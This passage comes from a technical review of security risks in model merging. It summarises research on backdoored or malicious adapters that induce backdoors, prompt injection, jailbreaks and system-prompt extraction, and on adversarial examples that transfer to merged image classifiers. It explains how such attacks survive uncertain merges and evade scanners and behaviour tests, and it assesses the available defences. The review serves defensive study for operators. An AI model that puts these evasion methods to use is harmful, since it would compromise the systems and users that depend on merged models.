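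A later version of this work, *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), describes an attack that uses merging to produce many backdoored adapters. The attacker trains one malicious adapter, merges it with many useful adapters that other people have shared, and uploads the results. The merging requires no further training, and each upload keeps both the useful skill and the backdoor. So an operator who downloads a single adapter and never merges anything may still be running an adapter that someone else merged.

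### RogueMerge and uncertainty about the merge

These attacks mostly target a single label or a short fixed answer. Long answers are harder for an attacker to control because a language model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If a merged model has a 90% chance of generating each token the attacker wants, it will generate an entire ten-token answer correctly about 35% of the time.

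*RogueMerge*, published in June 2026, describes an attack that copes with this problem and covers four threats:

- **Backdoors.** The model writes the attacker's chosen text whenever the trigger appears.
- **Prompt injection.** The model follows an instruction planted in the material it is processing and ignores the user's.
- **Jailbreaking.** The model more readily answers harmful requests.
- **System prompt extraction.** The model reveals the hidden instructions that the operator gave it.

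Only the first of these needs a secret trigger. In the other three, the malicious component makes the merged model more vulnerable to existing attack prompts, so strangers can exploit the weakness as easily as the supplier can.

Earlier attacks generally computed a harmful weight change in isolation, without accounting for the merge. RogueMerge assumes from the start that the attacker doesn't know how the component will be merged. During training, the attacker simulates many merges, with different coefficients and with the interference from other components that would most weaken the attack. The component has to remain both harmful and useful under all of these conditions. Training also accounts for variation in the wording of attack prompts.

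The attack works partly because the other components do little to cancel it. Two task vectors cancel out if they point in opposite directions, which means a cosine similarity of −1. The average similarity between the attack vectors and the clean ones was −0.01 for backdoors and 0.006 for jailbreaking, so they were almost at right angles. The attacker therefore mainly has to prepare for a small merging coefficient.

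The researchers built more than 170 merged language models with six merging algorithms: task arithmetic, TIES-Merging, DELLA, AIM, DARE and Model Breadcrumbs. The usual merge combined four versions of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned for instruction following, mathematics, multilingual questions and medical questions. For jailbreaking they added a fifth component trained for safety, which made the attacker's job harder. The table gives average success rates over the first four algorithms. In each cell, the first figure is for prompts like those in the attacker's training data and the second is for other kinds of prompt.

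| Threat | Clean merge | Best earlier merging attack | RogueMerge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 0% / 0% | 22.5% / 51.9% | 100% / 99.3% |
| Prompt injection | 29.5% / 34.6% | 43.3% / 44.4% | 48.3% / 47.3% |
| Jailbreaking | 2% / 27% | 18.5% / 53.5% | 77.3% / 68.3% |
| System prompt extraction | 7.8% / 8% | 39.8% / 39.4% | 78% / 78.9% |

The prompt-injection result is much less alarming than the others, since a clean merge was already fairly easy to fool and RogueMerge beat earlier attacks by only a few points. The RogueMerge paper attributes this to the model's limited ability to carry out the injected tasks. The attack success rate rose to about 57% on Qwen-2.5-7B, a more capable model.

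Simulating the merge accounted for much of the attack's strength. On prompts like those in training, ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of attack data gave a jailbreaking success rate of 4% after task arithmetic. Preparing the attack for an uncertain merge raised this to 42%, and also allowing for different wording raised it to 76%. The attack remained effective when the researchers changed the combination of components or the attacker's declared task. Jailbreaking success dropped from 88% to 63.8% as the merge grew to five tasks, so dilution still weakens the attack somewhat.

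The comparison with earlier attacks needs some care because attacks appear to work best in the setting for which their inventors tuned them. *RogueMerge* reports that Merge Hijacking scored 0% on backdoors in a rerun, although Yuan and colleagues had reported 91.8% to 100%. Yuan and colleagues had in turn rerun BadMerging on language models and got 0%, although it was nearly perfect on image classifiers. The experiments differ in their tasks, training data and target outputs, so the conflicting results could all be correct. A failed rerun shows that an attack doesn't carry over easily to a new setting, but an attacker who knows roughly what an operator is building can tune it again.

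### What to check before merging

#### The source and the exact file

The operator should record who uploaded each component, what data they say they used and which exact file went into the merge. Recording the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, lets the operator confirm later that nobody has replaced it. It's also worth looking for an adapter's original upload. If somebody has re-uploaded a popular adapter with a malicious one added, subtracting the original's weight changes from the re-upload's would expose the addition.

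A reputable source lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. Arora and colleagues point out that people can accidentally publish backdoored models after training on a poisoned public dataset. Zhang and colleagues consider companies that build a merged model together, where one of them, a known business partner, secretly sabotages its own contribution.

#### The base version

The next step is to subtract the stated base model's weights from the component's and check how large the difference is. A component built from another base, or from another version of the same base, tends to differ by much more than fine-tuning would explain. This check prevents failed merges and reveals careless or false descriptions.

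An operator shouldn't count on an unusual version of the base model for protection, because it does not stop a determined attacker. *RogueMerge* tested a malicious component prepared for the original Llama 3 by merging it with components from a version that had gone through further pretraining. The mismatch lowered backdoor success from 99.3% to 84.3% but hardly changed jailbreaking success, which was 69.8% with matching versions and 71.5% with mismatched ones.

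#### The size and location of the changes

The same subtraction shows whether the component contains any fine-tuning. If the difference is zero, somebody has re-uploaded the base model under a new name. In an average of four components, that copy would take up a quarter of the weight and contribute nothing. If the difference is confined to a few layers, or is much larger than in comparable models, the uploader should explain why.

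Unusually large changes are a reasonable warning sign for attacks that rely on amplification, but RogueMerge is harder to spot. The researchers measured the average cosine distance between each component's task vector and the others in the merge, where a distance of 1 means the vectors are at right angles. For jailbreaking, the malicious vector scored 0.9634, within the clean vectors' range of 0.9625 to 0.9798. Sorting the vectors into clean and malicious groups gave a silhouette score of 0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1 where a value close to zero means the groups overlap.

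A clean result from a backdoor scanner is also weak evidence that a component is safe. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct a hidden target answer from a model's output probabilities, gave RogueMerge's backdoor a score of 0.38, below its alarm threshold of 0.85. Another scanner failed to place the real trigger among its top 20 candidates. For image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small patch that makes a model assign every image to one class. Its anomaly score averaged 1.2 on their backdoored models, below the alarm threshold of 2.

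#### Behaviour

Accuracy tests would not detect RogueMerge. Its malicious components performed about as well on their declared task as a clean component, and merges containing them scored slightly higher on average than clean merges. An operator choosing between candidates by benchmark score might well pick the malicious one.

Tests with attack prompts are more useful. The operator can send the component known jailbreaks, injected instructions and attempts to extract a system prompt, then compare its responses with those of the base model and other components for the same task. If a malicious component weakens the model for everyone, the tester sees the same weakness an attacker would exploit. The basic form of RogueMerge's jailbreaking attack should stand out, because it raises the success rate on some prompts from 2% to more than 70%.

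The attacker can evade behaviour tests by making the weakness depend on a trigger. In the researchers' version of this attack, merged models without the trigger stayed within 3.5 percentage points of a clean merge on all three kinds of attack prompt. With the trigger, the attacks worked about as well as before. Behaviour tests are still worth running because they catch careless attackers and accidental damage, but a pass doesn't rule out an untested trigger. Testing components one at a time also misses those that do harm only in combination, and may miss those built to extract training data.

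### What repairs can achieve

An operator who can't find a backdoor may still try to weaken it. *RogueMerge* tests several repairs on merges made with task arithmetic.

| Repair | Backdoor | Prompt injection | Jailbreaking | System prompt extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 49% | 69.8% | 78% |
| Norm clipping, moderate | 40.5% | 44% | 40.3% | 68.3% |
| Norm clipping, strict | 0% | 36.7% | 29.5% | 66% |
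| Clean fine-tuning | 98.3% | 49% | 58.3% | 77.3% |
| Distillation | 59.8% | 45% | 65.5% | 74% |
| Pruning | – | 45% | 63% | 37.3% |

*Norm clipping* shrinks any task vector that is longer than a set limit $c$ and leaves shorter ones alone:

$$\tau' = \tau\cdot\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{c}{\lVert\tau\rVert}\right)$$

Moderate clipping cut backdoor success to about 40% and lowered utility, measured as performance relative to the base model, from 132% to 123%, which the researchers call a 10% loss. A merge of clean components without clipping also scored 123%, so an operator who expected an ordinary merge would have noticed no loss, though the researchers consider it prohibitive. Strict clipping removed the backdoor completely but lowered utility to 112%, which is a real loss. It did little against system prompt extraction, which seems not to depend on large weight changes.

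*Clean fine-tuning* means training the component a little more on data the operator trusts before merging it. This reduced jailbreaking from 69.8% to 58.3% but barely affected the other threats, and further rounds of training didn't help. Yuan and colleagues instead fine-tuned the merged model and then removed some of its weights, but their backdoor still worked every time. One probable reason is that clean examples never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to it.

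In *distillation*, one model learns to imitate another's answers. The researchers used a smaller instruction-following model from the Llama family as the teacher, and backdoor success fell from 99.3% to 59.8%. That is a substantial reduction, but the remaining success rate is still a serious problem. The attacker had not prepared specifically for any of these first three repairs, so an attacker who expected distillation might do better.

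*Pruning* removes the weights that appear most responsible for a harmful behaviour. The researchers consider the improvement slight, which is fair for jailbreaking, but pruning cut the success rate of system prompt extraction by more than half. They used samples of the actual attack to choose which weights to remove. An operator who doesn't know the attacker's goal would have to guess which ones to remove.

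Liu, Liu and colleagues found a repair that takes less work for one adapter. Deleting the adapter's changes to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, cut the backdoor's success rate from 92.5% to 35% without lowering the adapter's mathematics score. The backdoor happened to be concentrated in those layers, and an attacker who knew about this repair could try to train it into others.

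Some defences work on individual requests after deployment. Yuan and colleagues had another language model paraphrase each input, which sometimes removed the trigger and cut the attack success rate from 100% to between 38% and 45%. They also tried CleanGen, which replaces suspicious output tokens with those of a reference model. It blocked all backdoor attacks that forced a fixed answer, but accuracy on one task dropped from 84.8% to 56.8%. When the backdoor swapped one valid label for another, CleanGen let through about 70% of attacks.

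### Merging methods designed to suppress backdoors

Yang and colleagues' method, Defence-Aware Merging, builds a defence into the merge itself. It searches for small input changes that disrupt the model's predictions and uses them as a substitute for the unknown trigger. It then looks for the weights most sensitive to these changes and resets them to their values in the base model. A second search finds the weights over which the tasks interfere with one another, to minimise the accuracy lost in merging. The operator needs unlabelled examples of each task but no knowledge of the backdoor.

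Compared with existing merging methods, it lowered attack success by 2 to 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 1%. The loss of accuracy is small, but the defense doesn't help much if the attack success rate starts above 70%.

Pawlak and colleagues tested a defense in which the defender creates a backdoor with a simple known trigger, computes its backdoor vector and subtracts that vector during the merge. This can weaken an unknown backdoor because different backdoors share some weight changes. Against standard BadMerging, the defense reduced the attack's success rate from 27% to 17% on CIFAR100 and from 84% to 65% on ImageNet100. Against their own stronger attack, the rate fell from 97% to 89% on CIFAR100 but stayed above 99.8% on ImageNet100.

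RogueMerge's success depended partly on which ordinary merging algorithm was used. With DELLA, which drops weight changes at random but small ones more often, jailbreaking succeeded on 54% of prompts like those in the attacker's training data, compared with 76% to 92% for the other three algorithms in the main comparison. Backdoor success was 100% with all four, so switching algorithms is not a substitute for knowing where a component came from.

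Because detection is unreliable and repairs are only partial, the most dependable protection is to use fewer components from strangers. An operator with suitable data can fine-tune a component in-house. Each one in the *RogueMerge* experiments took 20,000 training examples, which is manageable for many tasks. If an outside component is unavoidable, moderate norm clipping looks like the best tested repair to try first, since it is easy to apply and reduced all four threats. Before relying on it, the operator should measure how clipping affects accuracy in a merge of trusted components.

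### Weights that owners have made unmergeable

A component's owner can also deliberately make it ruin a merge. Some developers publish a model for others to use but don't want anyone to absorb its skills into another product. They can alter the weights so that the model works normally on its own but fails when merged. MergeGuard is one method with this aim.

A model's owner can disrupt merging by reordering the units within a layer, which does not change the model's answers. Suppose two units have weights of 0.8 and −0.2 in the base model and in most models fine-tuned from it. If the owner swaps them, averaging the altered model with an ordinary one gives both units a weight of (0.8 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.3, and the merged network loses the difference between them.

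An operator who sees accuracy collapse after adding one component should consider this possibility before assuming an attack or a bug. In the example above, subtracting the base model gives a good clue. The weight went from 0.8 to −0.2, a change of −1.0, whereas fine-tuning usually moves a weight only slightly. Methods for aligning networks might undo a simple swap, but the owner has made their wishes fairly clear, so the operator should read the licence or ask for permission first.

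Zhang and colleagues and Pawlak and colleagues both suggest that a developer could also plant a resilient backdoor as a watermark, then use its trigger to check whether a merged model contains the developer's work. The operator cannot tell from the weights whether a hidden trigger is there to prove ownership or to cause harm, and anyone who learns the trigger can use it. A component with an undisclosed watermark should therefore not be merged until its owner explains what the trigger does.

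## Choosing a merging method with transfer attacks in mind

A merge of benign, accurate components can still be easy to attack, because it resembles models whose weights the attacker may already have. The merging formula affects how closely it resembles them. Gangwal and Sharma appear to be the only people who have measured this effect in detail. Their data support the claim that whether the attacker holds the base model or a component matters much more than which formula the operator used. Their own conclusion, that merging raises the risk of transfer attacks and better merging raises it further, is broader than the data support.

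### Why an attack on one model works on another

An attacker who holds a surrogate can compute its *gradient* for a given picture, a list of numbers giving how fast the loss would rise as each pixel gets brighter. Nudging every pixel in the direction that raises the loss pushes the surrogate towards a mistake. The target has its own gradient, $g$, which the attacker can't see. If the attacker moves the picture a small distance $\epsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss changes by roughly

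$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\phi$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the two gradients. A cosine of 1 means that the attack works as well as if the attacker had the target's own weights. At a cosine of 0, the gradients are at right angles and a small step does almost nothing. Researchers call this agreement *gradient alignment*.

Besides alignment, transfer depends on the target's sensitivity, measured by the length of $g$, and on how far its top label leads the others. A rise in loss changes the prediction only if it eliminates that lead. An attack may therefore succeed against a less confident model and fail against a more confident one, even if their gradients point the same way. This complicates any comparison between merged models of different accuracy.

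*Decision-boundary similarity* is the same idea on a larger scale. A model's decision boundary is the set of inputs where its top label switches. If two models have nearly the same boundary, a step that crosses one will usually cross the other.

Common ancestry encourages both kinds of similarity. *RobustBlack* (2024) lists both among the known causes of transfer, along with a smooth loss landscape and a fine-tuning relationship between the two models. The best controlled evidence on ancestry comes from deepfake detectors. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors with different architectures, pretraining and training data, then compared pairs that matched in one respect with pairs that didn't, holding the rest fixed. Sharing the exact architecture raised one attack's success rate by 22 percentage points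 and another's by 13. Sharing the pretraining raised them by 9 and 21 points. Fine-tuning evidently leaves many of the base model's weaknesses in place. None of the detectors was a merge, but a merged model shares its architecture and pretraining with its base model and every component.

Shared architecture alone does not ensure that attacks transfer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two image classifiers with the same architecture, one trained normally and the other on adversarial examples to make it resistant. A basic gradient attack prepared on the normal model fooled the resistant one 0.4% of the time, and the same attack prepared on the resistant model fooled the normal one 5.6% of the time. Attacks can also transfer better in one direction than the other. In *Backbone is All You Need* (2026), attacks prepared on other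 image models fooled a detector built on DINOv2 only 8% to 10% of the time, while attacks prepared on DINOv2 fooled the others about 30% of the time. A base model that resists attacks from other models may therefore still be a useful surrogate for preparing attacks on them.

### The experiment on merged classifiers

Gangwal and Sharma merged seven CLIP classifiers, which recognise cars, handwritten digits, road signs, house numbers, textures and two kinds of satellite scene. They used each of the four formulas with and without representation surgery, producing eight merged models. Gangwal and Sharma report results for 336 settings, covering every combination of the eight models, seven datasets and six attacks.

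Five of the six attacks use the gradient of a surrogate model, and the sixth is a query attack that needs no surrogate. FGSM, the simplest, takes one gradient step. NI-FGSM, the strongest overall, takes several steps with momentum. Gangwal and Sharma ran each of the five gradient attacks twice, once with the base model as the surrogate and once with the component model fine-tuned for the task under attack.

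Averaging their published NI-FGSM results over the seven datasets gives the share of predictions that the attack changed:

| Model under attack | Surrogate: base model | Surrogate: matching component |
|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | 76.3% | 93.6% |
| Task arithmetic | 63.9% | 93.5% |
| TIES-Merging | 68.7% | 94.2% |
| AdaMerging | 64.7% | 94.9% |
| Weight averaging with surgery | 71.9% | 95.2% |
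| Task arithmetic with surgery | 58.5% | 94.9% |
| TIES-Merging with surgery | 64.9% | 96.1% |
| AdaMerging with surgery | 63.1% | 96.0% |
| The single fine-tuned model | 50.4% | 97.6% (attacked with its own weights) |

An attacker with the right component changes about 95% of the merged model's predictions, and the choice of merging formula shifts that figure by less than three points. With only the base model, the attacker changes about two thirds of predictions, and the choice of formula can make a difference of as much as 18 points. Switching formulas therefore offers little protection against these attacks when an operator merges public components, but comparing them is more worthwhile when all the components are private.

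### What "over 95%" measures

The headline figure is the attack's average success rate on the eight merged models divided by its success rate on the surrogate, so it can be high simply because the attack performed badly on the surrogate.

Textures are the extreme case. Examples prepared on the base model changed 63.38% of the merged models' predictions but only 32.66% of the base model's own, which gives a relative rate of 194%. For handwritten digits the figures were 52.70% and 94.22%, which gives 56%. The relative rates make the attack on textures look more than three times as severe as the attack on digits, although their success rates against the merged models differed by 11 points.

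Attacks prepared on a model's own weights normally do best on that model, so the 32.66% success rate against the base model needs an explanation. Gangwal and Sharma suggest that the base model's low accuracy and noisy gradients weakened the attack. The way success was counted may also have lowered the figure. The base model misclassified 56% of the texture images before any attack. If the attack worked by raising the loss on the correct label, as their formulas imply, it could do so on those images without changing the model's wrong prediction, which would count as a failure.

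This one weak denominator raises the average considerably. The mean of the 14 relative rates (seven datasets with two surrogates each) is 98.5%, but it drops to 91.2% without the rate for textures attacked from the base model. Gangwal and Sharma also write that 10 of the 14 rates are above 95%, but only nine are in their published values. The rate for house numbers with a component surrogate is 94.92%, which reaches 95% only when rounded.

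Attacks crafted on the components change 95% of predictions, compared with 67% for attacks crafted on the base model. The ratio ranks these two surrogates in the wrong order, with a mean of 97% for the components and 100% for the base model.

### Is a merged model worse than the models it replaces?

An operator who decides against merging would probably serve the fine-tuned models separately. That makes the bottom row of the table the natural comparison.

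If the attacker has only the base model, a merged model is usually more vulnerable than a single fine-tuned model. Under NI-FGSM, it was more vulnerable in 50 of 56 comparisons. On handwritten digits, the attack changed 21.38% of the fine-tuned model's predictions and 36.50% to 71.98% of the merged models' predictions. Fine-tuning had moved the digit model some distance from the base, and merging moved it partway back.

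If the attacker has the component itself, merging slightly lowers the attack's success rate. The attacker then has full access to the separate model, and the attack succeeds against it 97.6% of the time, compared with about 95% after merging. This drop is too small to be much of a defence, but it shows that merging does not always increase transfer risk.

Accuracy complicates the comparison with the base surrogate because Gangwal and Sharma count any changed prediction as a success, including a change from one wrong label to another. The weight-averaged model classified only about 51% of textures correctly, yet the base-model attack changed 71% of its predictions. Even if the attack overturned every correct answer, about 20 of those 71 points would come from pictures the model had already got wrong, and changing those predictions does little for someone trying to evade a moderation service.

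But low accuracy can't explain all of the extra exposure, so some of it must come from the merge. On handwritten digits, AdaMerging was 99.4% accurate and the single fine-tuned model 99.7%, but transfer attacks changed 36.5% of AdaMerging's predictions and 21.4% of the fine-tuned model's.

Mamede and colleagues avoid the problem by counting an attack as successful only when it makes the detector accept a fake that it had previously caught. Wang and colleagues use only pictures that every model they compare classifies correctly before the attack. An operator who repeats these tests should also exclude inputs that were misclassified before the attack.

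Transfer rates also depend on how much the attacker is allowed to change each pixel. Gangwal and Sharma allow changes of up to 16 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and about 77 for handwritten digits. Wang and colleagues argue that changes of 16 levels can damage a picture enough to cause errors in many models, whether or not those models share a weakness. When they cut the limit from 16 levels to 4, the average transfer rate of the best attack in one comparison fell from 71.9% to 14.3%. Their models were less closely related than a merge and its components, so the drop for merged models might be smaller, but nobody has published that measurement. The rates in the table are best read as applying to attackers who can alter a picture fairly heavily.

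### Does better merging bring more exposure?

Gangwal and Sharma conclude that stronger merging methods are more exposed to transfer attacks, that representation surgery raises or lowers exposure depending on the surrogate, and that weight averaging is the most exposed method. They tested these conclusions by comparing merged models under the same dataset, attack and surrogate, with 70 matched pairs for each comparison between two formulas. The main tests of surgery pool all four formulas, which gives 140 pairs for each surrogate.

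Their main effect size, $r$, comes from a test that ranks the differences by size and checks whether they mostly favour one method. They call a value from 0.1 to 0.3 small, from 0.3 to 0.5 medium and anything higher large. A large $r$ means that the difference nearly always favours the same method, but it is a poor guide to how many percentage points separate the methods.

| More exposed method | Compared with | $r$ | $r$ with surgery on both |
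|---|---|---|---|
| AdaMerging | Task arithmetic | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| AdaMerging | TIES-Merging | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Weight averaging | Task arithmetic | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Weight averaging | TIES-Merging | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Weight averaging | AdaMerging | 0.44 | 0.59 |

All of these comparisons are statistically significant, but the 70 pairs are not independent. They come from seven datasets, one merged model per method and five closely related attacks, so the very small p-values overstate the evidence that the pattern would hold for a new set of tasks.

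#### Stronger methods

The gap between AdaMerging and task arithmetic is consistent and averages about 6 percentage points over the five attacks. Under NI-FGSM, the attack an operator has most reason to fear, the gap shrinks to about one point and is no longer statistically significant.

The comparison with TIES-Merging is less certain. The difference is not significant for any of the five attacks individually, and with NI-FGSM and the base surrogate, AdaMerging was actually 4 points less exposed than TIES-Merging.

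Weight averaging is the least accurate of the four methods and, by Gangwal and Sharma's third finding, the most vulnerable. They separately report that stronger merging increases transferability, but this holds only when averaging is excluded. If it held for all four methods, averaging would be the least vulnerable. An operator shouldn't choose a less accurate method in the hope of making the model harder to attack.

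#### Representation surgery

Surgery moves the merged model's internal representations closer to those of the original components. Because the merged model reuses each component's final classification layer, its decision boundaries also move closer to the component's and further from the base model's. This should weaken attacks prepared on the base model and strengthen attacks prepared on a component, which is broadly what happens.

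With the base surrogate, the fall was consistent across all five attacks ($r = 0.81$). With a component surrogate, the rise was weaker ($r = 0.34$), and FGSM produced the opposite result. Gangwal and Sharma then excluded FGSM and TI-FGSM, the two attacks without a significant rise, and got $r = 0.66$ for the other three. Their explanation that surgery helps against weak attacks is plausible, but excluding the results that didn't fit was bound to make the remaining effect look larger.

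Under NI-FGSM, surgery lowered exposure to the base surrogate by 2 to 5 percentage points, raised exposure to a component by 1 to 2 points, and improved accuracy by 7 to 16 points. An operator who still has the components, and whose system knows which task each request belongs to, has little reason to avoid surgery on security grounds.

#### Weight averaging

Gangwal and Sharma noticed that averaging was an outlier only after seeing the results, and they describe this part of the analysis as exploratory. The finding also depends on which model the attacker uses as a surrogate. Averaging was more exposed than AdaMerging under all five attacks when the surrogate was the base model, by about 12 points on average, but less exposed under four of the five when it was a component, by about one point on average.

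### Why averaging might be easier to hit

Their explanation starts from a regularity called cross-task linearity. When models share a base, averaging their weights gives a network whose internal features are close to the average of the components' features, layer by layer. At the last layer, this makes the averaged model behave much like an ensemble that averages the components' outputs. They conjecture that its gradient is therefore close to the centre of the components' gradients:

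$$g_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t\rVert}$$

A merged model is more exposed to transfer attacks when its gradient lies near the centre of its components' gradients. Suppose two components have gradients at right angles, (1, 0) and (0, 1). A merged gradient that matches the first has a cosine of 1 with it and 0 with the second, an average of 0.5. A gradient halfway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with both. Gangwal and Sharma prove that, in general, no direction has a higher average cosine with a set of vectors than the mean of their unit vectors.

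They then measured the cosine between a merged model's gradient and the centre, which averaged 0.028 for weight averaging and 0.009 for the other methods. The cosine between the merged model's gradient and the surrogate's averaged 0.083 for weight averaging and 0.009 for the other methods. All four values are larger than chance would typically produce. A picture fed to CLIP has about 150,000 colour values, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of around 0.003 in size. Even a cosine of 0.083 corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees, but a slight tilt towards the surrogate, added up over every pixel, can be enough to change a label.

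The measurements support the claim that averaging is better aligned with the surrogates, but they are less convincing about the reason. If averaging were vulnerable because it places the merged model at the centre of the components, it should be especially vulnerable to attacks prepared on components. It wasn't under most of the attacks, but it was when the attacker used the base model.

Distance from the base model is a simpler explanation and fits that pattern better. Averaging seven models gives each task vector less than half of task arithmetic's usual coefficient. The merged model therefore stays closer to the base, and examples prepared on the base should transfer to it more easily. Nobody has tested this directly, but running task arithmetic at a range of coefficients would show whether attacks prepared on the base become less effective as the coefficient rises.

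Either explanation is a reason not to average many components. Among the other formulas, task arithmetic has the lowest exposure in the table with either surrogate, although the margins are small. With surgery, it reached 82.9% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for AdaMerging with surgery. Whether five points less exposure to the base surrogate justifies losing three points of accuracy depends on the service. If the components are public, exposure to a component surrogate stays at about 95%, so giving up that accuracy gains little.

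### Attackers who need a particular label

The targeted attacks, for which Gangwal and Sharma picked a wrong label at random, show the gap between the surrogates more clearly. Attacks prepared on the base model almost never transferred, even though they worked on the base model up to 99.7% of the time. The relative rate for attacks prepared on a component ranged from 57% on road signs to nearly 100% on handwritten digits.

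Targeted tests also help with Wang and colleagues' worry about damaged pictures, because heavy distortion can make a model give a wrong answer but is very unlikely to produce a particular one chosen in advance. The components' success on targeted attacks is therefore good evidence of a shared weakness. The base model's success on untargeted attacks is harder to interpret. Image damage may explain part of it, but the failure of targeted attacks doesn't prove this, because they are much harder to transfer.

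The choice of merging method made more difference in targeted attacks than in untargeted ones. With a component surrogate, targeted attacks succeeded 76% of the time on average against task arithmetic, 79% against AdaMerging, 81% against weight averaging and 83% against TIES-Merging. On textures, the success rate ranged from 44% for task arithmetic to 68% for weight averaging. An operator worried about one specific misclassification, such as a picture of a gun being labeled "acceptable", can take this as mild support for task arithmetic, but keeping the gun classifier private would help far more.

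### Surrogates with a different architecture

Gangwal and Sharma repeated the attacks with surrogates built on ResNet-50, an older kind of network, against merged models built on a vision transformer. The average relative rate was 89% for the ResNet base model and 114% for fine-tuned ResNets. Taken at face value, the mismatched fine-tuned ResNets were better surrogates than matching components, whose rate was 97%.

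The ratio is high again because its denominator is small: the attacks changed only 54% of the fine-tuned ResNets' own predictions. Attacks using the fine-tuned ResNets changed 59% of the merged models' predictions, compared with 95% for attacks using matching components. Attacks using the ResNet base model changed 40%, compared with 67% for the matching base. The defender clearly succeeded only on handwritten digits, where attacks using the ResNet base model changed just 6.6% of predictions.

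So hiding the architecture would help somewhat if an operator could manage it, but not enough to rely on. Testing with only a ResNet surrogate could also mislead an operator, who might report 40% and feel fairly safe.

Mamede and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. Pictures altered using a single surrogate, chosen without regard to the target, fooled their detectors 7% of the time with one attack and 20% with the other. They then counted a picture as vulnerable if *any* surrogate in the collection produced a version that fooled the target. Even when they excluded every surrogate with the target's architecture or its full training data, 64% of pictures were vulnerable. That is an upper limit, because a real attacker would need to find out which version worked. But a low success rate with one surrogate reflects the choice of surrogate more than the robustness of the model under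 test.

### The milder conclusion a month earlier

*Investigating Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Model Merging* (Gangwal and Sharma, 2025), a poster presented at a conference in Hanoi in August 2025, reported a smaller version of this work with two merging methods and three datasets. Attacks did no better on the merged model than on the surrogate in 46 of 48 cases, and a stronger merging method did not increase attack success in 15 of 24. The poster concluded that merging "could provide" a free lunch of robustness. The full study, dated the following month, argues the opposite and explicitly challenges the poster's view.

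The change comes partly from more data and partly from a different way of judging the same kind of result. In 89 of the later study's 112 NI-FGSM cases, attacks did no better on the merged model than on the surrogate, so by the poster's test merging still "reduces" the success of most attacks. If an attack's success rate falls from 99% on the surrogate to 95% on the merged model, the poster's test counts that as a reduction, while the later study reports a relative rate of 96% and treats it as evidence that merging cannot defend. The second reading is more useful to an operator, because the attack still succeeds 95% of the time on the merged model.

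In both versions, a fine-tuned component was a better surrogate than the base model, and the poster already warned that merging an open-source component increases the risk. As of December 2026, no one seems to have independently replicated either version.

### Cleaning up the inputs

If the formula can't do much, an operator might try to remove the attacker's changes before the picture reaches the model. Gangwal and Sharma tried four such defences on the car dataset:

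- **Bit-depth reduction** rounds colours to fewer levels.
- **JPEG compression** discards fine detail.
- **Small random noise** tries to drown out the attacker's pattern.
- **Crop ensembling** classifies many cropped and rescaled versions of the picture and averages the answers.

The first three defences made no significant difference to attack success. Crop ensembling lowered it modestly, but it required running the model 30 times per image and substantially reduced accuracy on normal images. The attacker had not prepared for these defences, so the results are close to the best a defender could expect.

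Random noise probably fails because the attack has pushed the picture too deep into the wrong region for a little noise to bring it back. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports that CLIP's representation of an adversarial picture is more stable under small noise than its representation of a normal one. Only stronger noise disturbs the adversarial representation, but it also hurts performance on normal pictures.

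More elaborate clean-up doesn't obviously solve the problem. Diffusion purifiers use an image-generating model to redraw the picture without the attacker's changes. Wang and colleagues crafted attacks against one such purifier and tried them on eight other defences, including simple filters, JPEG compression and several diffusion methods. The attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, changing each pixel by no more than 4 levels. These defences tend to leave the same parts of a picture sensitive, so an attacker who can beat a public purifier has a good chance against a private one. The tests used the same classifier behind every purifier, which favours the attacker, but an operator who uses a public base model gives attackers much the same advantage.

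Defences designed for CLIP do somewhat better. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* describes a "counterattack", in which the defender uses CLIP's own image encoder to alter a suspicious picture so that its encoding moves away from where the attacker put it. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) improves on this method. On one of the satellite datasets that Gangwal and Sharma used, it raised CLIP's accuracy under attack from 0.03% to 20.2%, compared with 12.2% for the earlier counterattack. It also raised accuracy on normal pictures. But the attacker could change each pixel by only one intensity level, a sixteenth of what Gangwal and Sharma allowed. Neither method has results for merged models.

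*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) addresses attackers who prepare adversarial examples on a public base model and use them against models fine-tuned from it. The defense aims to harden the encoder once, so that the protection lasts across many later tasks without reducing normal accuracy. An operator would have to apply it before merging, and whether the protection would survive merging is an open question.

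### Merging for robustness

Gangwal and Sharma propose changing what the merge optimises. A method that already searches for good coefficients, such as AdaMerging, could also penalise merges that are easy to attack from a surrogate, giving up some accuracy. They haven't built this. They also suspect that accuracy and resistance to transfer fundamentally conflict, because a good merge has to resemble its components. That may be true when the attacker has a component, but when the attacker has the base model, the more accurate formulas were less exposed than averaging, and surgery improved both accuracy and resistance.

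Two papers on "robust model merging" could help with accuracy, but neither offers a defence against altered inputs. Yang et al. (2026), in *MergOPT*, fine-tune components to lose less accuracy when merged, treating the other components' weights as the "adversarial" disturbance. *DisTaC* (2025) prepares task vectors for difficult merges, such as those in which one vector is five to seven times as long as another. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) examines shared weakness in language models by testing whether a merged model can inherit a security risk from its base.

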